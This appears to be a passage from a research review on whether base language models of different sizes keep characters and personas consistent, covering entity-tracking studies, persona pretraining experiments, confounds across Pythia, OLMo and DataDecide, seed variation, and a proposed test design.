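### Keeping track of facts and characters

A character can't stay consistent if the model doesn't keep track of what has happened to her. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) measured this ability in base models of many sizes. In one story, Emma puts a wallet into a bag, moves the wallet to a box and glances out of the window. The test compared the probabilities of two continuations, one where she picks the wallet up from the box and one where she picks it up from the bag. The hardest stories had four objects and four places.

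With chance at 50%, accuracy in the Pythia suite rose steadily from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. Each tenfold increase in parameters multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. People who read the stories under time pressure scored 79.3%, a level Pythia reached at 410 million parameters. Replacing the objects with invented words such as "gallel" changed accuracy by less than 3 points, so the models were not simply relying on where people usually keep things.

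Larger models also handled complicated stories better. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model was 18 points less accurate on the most complex stories than on the simplest, while the 13-billion-parameter model was only 7 points less accurate. However, the 32-billion-parameter model scored below the 13-billion one, possibly because its developers had changed the training process.

This is clear evidence that larger base models follow a text better, but it covers only part of what a persona needs. Each example story has just one person in it, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can track who said or did what. The simplest stories may also be too easy. In the printed example, the wrong continuation names a place the story hasn't mentioned, so a model could pass by favoring words already in the story.

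Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined how models internally track entities as their states change in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* The models gathered the relevant information at the last token, once the question was clear, rather than updating a record of the situation as they read. They handled the removal of an object with a fragile, global "suppression tag", which led to predictable mistakes. If models treat facts about people the same way, they have to reconstruct a character from the earlier text each time they need those facts. This could explain some of the contradictions in long life stories, but nobody has tested the connection.

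Model size has a less certain effect on consistency in long stories. Across five sizes of Qwen2.5, *When Stories Evolve* found that each doubling of parameters raised a measure of sustained story generation by about 19 percentage points, but consistency did not reliably rise. The smallest models' consistency scores are hard to interpret because few of their stories lasted long enough to judge, and a model that stops early has fewer chances to contradict itself.

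Depth may matter here as well as parameter count, as it did for TinyStories. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared ordinary models with grown models, which gained layers during training, and looped models, which run the same layers repeatedly. The grown and looped models predicted the first few tokens of a text worse than the ordinary model, but improved more as the context grew. The looped model, which had far fewer distinct parameters, still predicted worse overall. Two models with the same number of parameters may therefore differ in how well they use what a character said earlier.

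### Working out who is writing

A model can retain every earlier sentence and still fail to infer what their author is like. The blurred model in the earlier example of bold and cautious authors has this problem.

The closest evidence from very small models comes from *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025), which tested whether Pythia models could pick up an abstract pattern from the prompt and continue it. In one version of the task, models with up to 70 million parameters almost never succeeded. Accuracy was 20% at 160 million parameters, 50% at 410 million and 81% at 1.4 billion, but larger models scored as low as 64%. In a harder version, even the 12-billion-parameter model reached only 24%.

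*Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (2025) distinguishes a model's starting accuracy from how quickly it improves with more examples in the prompt. In the Qwen3 family, starting accuracy hardly changed with size, but larger models improved faster. If models learn to imitate an author or character in the same way, a test that gives them one sentence by a character could miss an advantage of larger models that would be obvious after ten.

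Larger models don't pick up every cue more readily. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025), the examples in the prompt paired one answer with long texts and the other with short ones. OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters learned this misleading association to varying degrees, but size had no consistent effect. A model of almost any size might therefore copy an author's long-windedness, while inferring the author's opinions might take more parameters.

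Studies of real writing also find that larger models generally do better. *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025) tested how well models identify the author of a passage from a novel. Larger models were more accurate, though the gain per added parameter shrank. Llama 3 8B did best, and both it and one other large model were about 6.5 times as accurate as chance on novels they had not trained on. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could infer personal attributes from people's writing. Larger models generally did better within the Llama 2 and Qwen3 families, but Llama 2 13B did much worse than several smaller models, and Gemma 4 12B beat Qwen3 14B.

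Very small models may recognise some features of style without being able to use them. Finke and colleagues trained probes to identify a story's topic, theme, style and narrative features from the activations of their story models. Probes did best on a 30-million-parameter model and were often only half as accurate on a 1.25-million-parameter one.

Models also recognise an author's style more easily if they were trained on examples of it. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) found that leading models were more likely to name authors they reported being familiar with, and could imitate users whose writing they recognised. Another model judged the imitations, so human readers might have found them less convincing. The models tested were very large and post-trained, but if smaller base models have learned fewer kinds of writer, they would have fewer characters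 to draw on, however well they used the context.

### Not understanding the question

Results on the stories about Emma also depended heavily on the form of the test. When Drożdż and Heilbron asked directly where an object was and requested a one-word answer, the base models performed at or below chance. Yet the probabilities they assigned to the two continuations showed that they had followed the story. Tuning raised OLMo 2's accuracy on the direct questions by up to 52.4 percentage points but did not improve its choice between continuations.

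Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, had already found this pattern in 13 base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They measured each ability in two ways. To test word prediction, for example, they either read off the probability of a passage's last word or first asked, "What word is most likely to come next in the following text?" Asking usually made performance worse, and the drop tended to be larger in smaller models, with a statistically significant effect of size in three of the four tasks. The drop also shrank with further training in ten checkpoints of OLMo 7B.

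Pythia was an exception. Its loss stayed roughly the same across sizes on most tasks, and even the 12-billion-parameter model was close to chance when asked which of two sentences was more grammatical. Hu and Frank suggest that Pythia was trained on too little text. Pythia models might therefore fail a personality questionnaire at every size, even if the larger ones wrote more consistent characters.

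Tuning doesn't always solve the problem either. The small post-trained models in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* had an extreme A-bias, choosing the first letter shown about 95% of the time. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning did not help. The researchers corrected for the bias by summing each option's log-probabilities over four answer orders.

The researchers also checked directly for format failure by measuring how much probability a model put on the four answer letters. In one model, further training on chemistry texts reduced this from 60% to 13%. That model scored 40.1% on a test of values, but its score rose to about 55% when the researchers began the answer for it with words such as "The best course of action is option". The first score understated how much of its values the model had kept, because the model had become less likely to answer with a letter.

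### A persona that appears after tuning

A model may also have a trait that doesn't show up in its answers, even when it understands the question. Apertus-8B had a direction for humour long before it could reliably write humorous text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (August 2026) offers a different kind of evidence because it put a persona into the training data, which made it possible to check when that persona appeared.

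The researchers began with a constitution of 35 principles on subjects such as honesty, autonomy and harm. A language model used these principles to write short first-person comments on about 10% of the pretraining documents. The researchers inserted each comment into its document after a special marker for the assistant. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text.

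The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. At each scale, the team included the comments throughout pretraining for some models, only near the end for others, and not at all for the rest. All the models then received the same tuning on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant spoke as the intended persona. The table shows how much better the tuned models did when pretrained with the comments throughout than when pretrained without them.

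| Test after tuning | Gain with 1.7 billion parameters | Gain with 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the action that fits the constitution | 11 points | 11.5 points |
| The same, hard questions only | About 6 points | About 18 points |
| Avoiding the risky action in moral dilemmas | 2.2 points | 18.2 points |

The effect grew with scale on two of these tests. The training did not include the dilemmas, so the larger model seems to have generalised the persona's values better. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, whereas the small model kept the same priorities as the ordinary models.

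The study can't show that the extra parameters caused this, because the larger model had less than twice as many parameters but was trained on five times as many tokens and about five times as many comments. Its training used about nine times the compute by the 6ND formula. The error margins also don't include differences between repeated training runs, and most small models scored close to chance on the hard questions, so it is hard to tell the training recipes apart.

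Before tuning, the comments made little difference to the 3-billion-parameter models, with a gap of only 2.8 points on the moral dilemmas. The base model may have learned the persona but not used it in its answers, possibly because the plain-text prompt didn't indicate that it should answer as that persona.

Another experiment supports this explanation. The researchers removed every tuning example that cited a particular principle. On questions where that principle was relevant, the model that had seen the comments throughout pretraining still cited it, on average, 21% as often as it did after full tuning, while the ordinary model never did. Some knowledge of the persona must therefore have come from pretraining. However, remembering which principles a persona cites is much easier than staying in character, and the researchers did not test long conversations.

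### Is the limit capacity or training?

A small model may lack the capacity to represent many distinct authors, or its training may not have taught it to use the capacity it has. Comparing sizes within one suite is the best test of capacity. Pythia models trained on the same data improved steadily with size on the stories about Emma, which points to an effect of parameter count. On LAMBADA, the small Pythia models levelled off while the 12-billion-parameter model kept improving. This also suggests that more training can't fully replace size.

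Training also has a large effect on these scores. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model scored 88.5% on the stories, almost the same as Pythia's 89.6% at 12 billion parameters. OLMo 2 was trained on trillions of tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* found that Qwen3 had to reach 8 billion parameters before it learned abstract tasks from examples faster than the 1-billion-parameter Evo2, a model of DNA sequences. But newer models don't always do better. On the pattern task where Pythia scored 63% at 1 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 scored 25% at the same size.

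Ordinary pretraining may also teach models too little about individual authors, because it usually presents each document separately. *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* (2026) continued training an 8-billion-parameter model with each author's earlier writing as context, and the resulting model did better on several tasks. Apparently, the model could learn more about authors without more parameters. The study did not compare model sizes or test whether the characters the model wrote became more consistent.

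The capacity explanation is weakest for questionnaires. The tuned Flan-PaLM with 8 billion parameters passed checks that the base PaLM with 62 billion failed, so a shortage of parameters can't be the whole reason for the base model's failure. Tuning may have taught the small model to answer rating questions or made it better at portraying the people described in the prompts. The results fit either explanation, though the work on direct questions makes the first one plausible. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) found that the consistency of stated preferences did not follow parameter count across 16 post-trained models. For example, Llama 8B was about as consistent as a version of GPT-5.4 that reasons before answering.

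None of this shows that small models are coherent in other ways. Flan-PaLM was tested only on rating single statements, not on writing in a person's voice or staying in character through a long conversation. In other post-trained models, questionnaire scores barely predicted behaviour. Tuning can also improve a model's answers to questions while weakening its understanding of a story. It made the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model better at saying where an object was, but reduced its accuracy in choosing the right continuation from 88.5% to 78.0%.

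## What confounds a comparison of base models of different sizes?

A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model follows short stories about as well as a Pythia model with twelve times as many parameters, so size alone can't explain how well a base model keeps track of a text. Models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too, which may include the amount of text they trained on, the years that text comes from, and the final stages of training. Each of these is a confound because it could produce what looks like an effect of size.

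Pythia comes closest to isolating size because all its models were trained on the same text in the same order, but it has repeated training runs only for small models. Newer families such as OLMo add instruction-style text near the end of training. The only direct measurement suggests that adding this text doesn't necessarily make a base model talk like an AI assistant. However, that measurement covers only small models, and Olmo 3 has since added example conversations with an assistant.

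### What the open model families offer

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each on about 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a collection of English text. They released 154 checkpoints of each model: one from before training, ten from the first 512 steps, and then one every 1,000 steps, or 2.1 billion tokens. They also trained all eight sizes again on a version of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. That version has only 207 billion tokens, so those models went through it about one and a half times.

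The Allen Institute for AI develops the OLMo models. *OLMo* (2024) describes the first release, which had one model with 1 billion parameters and two with 7 billion. It included more than 500 checkpoints and tools that show what text a model had been trained on by each step. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes the second generation, and Olmo 3 is the third. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), from the same institute, presents a suite of models for comparing training data. The suite has models of 14 sizes trained on each of 25 data mixes, always with 100 tokens per parameter.

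The table shows what changes along with size in each family. The last column uses the 6ND formula.

| Family | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter, smallest and largest model | Increase in compute, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | 300 billion at every size | 4,300 and 25 | 170-fold |
| DataDecide | 4 million to 1 billion | 0.4 billion to 100 billion | 100 and 100 | 62,500-fold |
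| OLMo 2 | 7, 13 and 32 billion | 4.05, 5.6 and 6.6 trillion | 580 and 210 | 7-fold |
| Olmo 3, first stage | 7 and 32 billion | 5.9 and 5.5 trillion | 840 and 170 | 4-fold |

The largest DataDecide model has 250 times as many parameters as the smallest and was trained on 250 times as much text. If it portrayed characters more consistently, either difference could be the reason. The larger OLMo 2 models also have both more parameters and more training text than the smaller ones. The Pythia models were all trained on the same amount of text, so total training text can't explain a difference between them, but the small models saw far more text per parameter.

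### Equal tokens are not equal training

Very long training can harm a small model. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) tested Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on multiple-choice tasks. Between roughly steps 10,000 and 100,000 (of 143,000), accuracy fell at every size except the largest, and fell most in the smallest models. Comparing only the final checkpoints could therefore exaggerate the benefit of size.

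A researcher could instead match the number of tokens per parameter. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model finishes training at 25 tokens per parameter, a ratio the 1-billion model reaches at about step 12,000 and the 70-million model shortly before step 1,000. But this introduces another confound, because the smaller models' checkpoints come from partway through training. Developers gradually lower the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters, and a model usually improves as the rate falls. Mid-run checkpoints haven't had that benefit, which made their quality so hard to judge that Ettinger and colleagues averaged the weights of four nearby checkpoints to monitor the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The problem may be smaller if the aim is only to rank models, since Magnusson and colleagues found that intermediate checkpoints ranked data mixes as accurately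 as finished models that had used the same compute.

A fixed ratio of tokens to parameters can also leave the smallest models with too little training text. In Pythia, answers stop being random at around step 1,000. Van der Wal and colleagues link this to earlier research that found in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt, emerging at about 2.5 billion tokens. At 100 tokens per parameter, any model with fewer than 25 million parameters finishes training before that point. If in-context learning emerges after a certain number of tokens, such a model might fail to use clues about a speaker because it was trained on too little text, not because it was too small.

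The way parameters are counted also affects the comparison. Only 19 million of the smallest Pythia model's 70 million parameters lie outside the embedding layers. Biderman and colleagues recommend excluding those layers from the count for most analyses, which makes the suite's size range 600-fold instead of 170-fold. Depth also doesn't rise steadily with size. The 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers, while the 1-billion-parameter model has 16. Extra layers helped the small story models stay consistent, so a dip in coherence at 1 billion parameters might come from that model's smaller number of layers.

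In OLMo 2, the 13-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models have the same width, but the larger one has 64 layers instead of 40 and uses a more efficient version of attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier tokens. It was also trained with a lower peak learning rate. Any of these differences might help explain why the larger model did worse on the stories about Emma.

### Two runs of the same model

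Training starts from random parameters and usually shuffles the text, so two runs of the same recipe produce different models. A random seed is a number that fixes these random choices, which makes a run repeatable. Van der Wal and colleagues trained nine more models at each of five Pythia sizes, for a total of ten seeds per size including the original run. Each new seed changed both the starting parameters and how documents were packed into training batches.

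Average accuracy was similar across seeds, but the individual answers were not. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

From about step 10,000 onwards, κ was around 0.5. If a model uses four options equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a κ of 0.5 means that two runs choose the same option on 62.5% of the questions and disagree on the other 37.5%, despite having nearly the same score. These questions had correct answers, which makes runs more likely to agree. Two seeds might well express quite different opinions and traits, where there is no correct answer to learn.

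Two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs had accuracies more than two standard deviations from the average on at least one task, and they were the only runs whose loss suddenly spiked during training. A study that happened to use one of them would misjudge models of that size. Scores on gender-bias tests also varied a lot between seeds, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute to unreliable tests rather than real differences in bias. Many persona tests have the same weaknesses, such as few items or poor wording.

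DataDecide found that the standard deviation between runs at 1 billion parameters reached 2 percentage points of accuracy for some data mixes. With that much noise and one run per size, a gap between two sizes would have to exceed about 5.5 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. With ten runs per size, a gap of about 1.8 points would be enough. Almost all the comparisons of base models by size in earlier sections used one run per size.

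### Instruction-style text near the end of training

Text used late in training can noticeably change a model's behaviour. Biderman and colleagues retrained the last 7% and the last 21% of some Pythia runs on text with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. This lowered the models' scores on a test of gender bias.

For OLMo 2, Walsh and colleagues drew the midtraining text from a pool that included 17 billion tokens of FLAN, a collection of existing language tasks rewritten as instructions and answers. The 7-billion-parameter model is the average of three midtraining runs on 50 billion tokens each. The two larger models are averages of four longer runs, so midtraining also differs between sizes.

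About 6% of Olmo 3's 100-billion-token midtraining mix is instruction data, and another 8% is reasoning written out by other models. The instruction data include 1.1 billion tokens from Tülu 3, a set of example conversations for supervised fine-tuning that was not in the OLMo 2 pool.

Ettinger and colleagues also tested how to format these conversations. When they kept the special tokens that mark the turns of a chat, the base model began to produce those tokens in its answers. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 49% to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. When they used ordinary words instead, the score fell only to 46%. In the final mix, they separated messages with blank lines. Scores on a persona test could be skewed in the same way if one model had learned to produce such tokens and another hadn't.

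Researchers can avoid the midtraining confound by testing the last checkpoint before midtraining, which is public for Olmo 3. Midtraining can't explain the persona vectors in Olmo 3 7B, because they already worked after 13 billion tokens of pretraining.

### How often base models speak as an AI

Recent web text also contains conversations with chatbots, and a model might learn from them to answer as an assistant. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, tested for this in two base models, Pythia 410M and OLMo 2 1B. The prompts raised ten subjects, such as whether the speaker is conscious, has feelings or is made of parameters. Each subject was raised in five ways, including a plain question and a story in which a chatbot hears the question. Šekrst sampled 1,250 continuations from each checkpoint and counted those in which the writer spoke as an AI in the first person. The table compares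 these counts with how often a stock phrase appears in the training text.

| | Pythia 410M, base | OLMo 2 1B, base | OLMo 2 1B, after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "As an AI language model", per billion tokens of text | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 |
| Continuations that speak as an AI | 0.15%, all checkpoints | 1.8%, final checkpoint | 31.1% |

The 0.28 figure comes from a collection that resembles OLMo 2's training text but isn't identical to it. Šekrst read all 62 cases from Pythia and found that they were accidental. In OLMo 2, 74% of the cases across its base checkpoints came from the chatbot story, and the base model wrote as an AI in only 0.8% of its answers to plain questions. It mentioned AI systems in the third person far more often, in 29% of continuations.

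Recent web text did not teach the base model the usual AI denials of having feelings, although Šekrst had expected it to. Given the opening "As an AI language model, I don't have", the finished base model gave "access" a probability of 0.96 and "feelings" 0.001, as the phrases' frequency in ordinary English would suggest. Supervised fine-tuning raised the probability of "feelings" to 0.25.

The answers became more dependent on the prompt with training. Before training, the share of continuations that denied having an inner life varied by 0.4 percentage points across the five kinds of prompt. By the end, it varied by 45 points in Pythia and 43 in OLMo 2. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a story and a direct question call for different replies, but it gives no sign that a default character forms during training.

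Nearly all the prompts behind these figures were about minds or machines, so the true rate of unprompted AI talk is probably lower still. OLMo 2's result also may not apply to Olmo 3. Šekrst estimates that the fine-tuning set that changed OLMo 2 so much had about 0.65 billion tokens. Olmo 3's midtraining included 1.1 billion tokens of similar conversations, but as plain text mixed with a great deal of other material. Nobody seems to have measured how often Olmo 3's base version speaks as an AI.

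A prompt that calls for an assistant gives very different results. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models 100 harmful requests, using labels such as "USER:" and "ASSISTANT:". The models refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their post-trained versions. LLaMA 1 7B, which was trained on web text from before ChatGPT, refused about half. Its refusals were short and blunt, while those of the two newer models often resembled a chatbot's.

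In the discussion of these results, one participant reported that Pythia 12B refused 13% of requests, and 100% when the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite AI assistant. Pythia's training text doesn't contain the phrase "As an AI language model", so a base model can evidently learn to play an obliging assistant from older text. Another participant noted that the "base" version of Qwen2 had trained on instruction data and on text from earlier Qwen models. We can therefore learn little about the effect of size by comparing refusal rates across model families.

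*Alignment Pretraining* isolated this kind of influence by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varying only the text about AI systems. Repeating the experiment at several sizes would show whether larger models absorb more from such text. A similar test is possible without training new models, because DataDecide has models at 14 sizes for each of its data mixes, two of which leave out FLAN and Reddit. If conversations on Reddit teach a model to keep speakers apart, models trained without them should do so less well. The effect might depend on size, however. DataDecide used 150-million-parameter models to predict which of two data mixes would be better at 1 billion parameters, and the predictions were right about 80% of the time.

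In an online discussion of the persona selection model, one commenter described GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, as an impersonal language machine. The commenter said its text might contain many voices, one or none, and that it would need a constant prompt to keep a single persona. Another replied that base models do appear to have personas by default and that the impersonal manner comes from later training. Neither offered measurements, and one participant admitted having misread "have personas" as having one dominant self. Even if newer base models do seem more like someone in particular, they differ from GPT-J in training text as well as size.

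### A "scaling law for persona"

Africa and Irving (2026), in *Thousand-dimensional structure*, suggest that perhaps a thousand dimensions could describe how a model's traits vary together, far fewer than its trillions of parameters. They hope to find this structure in pretrained models and follow it through later training. A commenter welcomed the plan but asked for "a scaling law for persona". Much persona research uses small models because they are accessible, and the commenter worried that a trait represented by one simple direction in a small model might not be as simple in a large one.

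Another participant suspected the opposite, that clean internal structure is easier to find in larger models, because three recent interpretability methods seemed to give much nicer results on models such as Claude than on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen or a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The first commenter replied that they had no particular intuition about personas but had seen many small-model results fail to hold in larger models.

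Neither side has much evidence about base models. Claude differs from Qwen and Llama in training data and post-training as well as size, so comparing Claude with them has every confound described here. The study of trait directions in seven base models found almost no human-like arrangement at any size up to 14 billion parameters, which supports neither view.

Magnusson and colleagues use a form of scaling law that could be adapted to personas. It has two steps:

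L = A/C^α + E

score = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The first equation predicts the loss L from the training compute C, where E is the loss that no amount of compute removes. The second converts the loss into a test score along an S-shaped curve. The other letters are constants that the researcher fits to the data. If the score measures within-text coherence, the second equation implies that two models with the same loss should be equally coherent, whatever their sizes, a prediction that can be tested. Such a law might still be of limited use for forecasting. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions, and none was a more efficient way to choose between data mixes than testing them all at one small model size.

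### A test that would separate the causes

The pieces of a better test mostly exist, but nobody appears to have put them together for personas.

| Part of the test | What it rules out | What researchers have done so far |
|---|---|---|
| All eight Pythia sizes at the same training steps | Differences in the text or its order | Released the models, and used several sizes to test story tracking, survey answers and steering towards single words |
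| Ten seeds at each size | Chance differences between runs | Trained them from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and tested accuracy and gender bias |
| Every answer order, plus a question with the opposite meaning | A preference for one letter or for "yes" | Reordered census answers for Pythia and other models; tried opposite questions on Llama 2 |
| Distance of the answers from an even split | Undecided answers that score as consistent | Measured it on the same census questions |
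| A choice between an in-character and an out-of-character continuation, followed by free writing | Failure to understand the answer format | Compared paired continuations in Pythia, about where objects are rather than what people are like |
| Checkpoints before and during midtraining | Effects of instruction-style text | Counted AI self-references in OLMo 2 1B |

The paired continuations matter most for Pythia, which did badly on direct questions even at 12 billion parameters. A test could introduce a timid character in a passage, then compare the probabilities the model assigns to a timid and a reckless next action. In other passages, the reckless action would be the one that fits. For the free writing, judges would count breaks in character and report how many texts were too garbled to judge. Without the second count, the smallest models might look consistent because only their best texts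 were scored.

If coherence rises with size among models trained on the same number of tokens, parameter count matters. If models with equal loss are equally coherent, size helps only by improving prediction in general. If the larger model is still more coherent at equal loss, that would suggest it handles characters better than its loss implies. Checkpoints matched on loss would come from different points in the learning-rate schedule, though, so small differences between them wouldn't be convincing. A jump in coherence during midtraining would point to the instruction data, or at least to something in the data mix used late in training.

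The main thing missing is repeated training runs above 410 million parameters, which van der Wal and colleagues left out because of the compute required. The second copy of Pythia is only a rough substitute, since its training text differs. But by the 6ND formula, nine more runs at 1 billion parameters would take about 1.6 × 10^22 operations, less than the 2.2 × 10^22 for the single existing run at 12 billion parameters.
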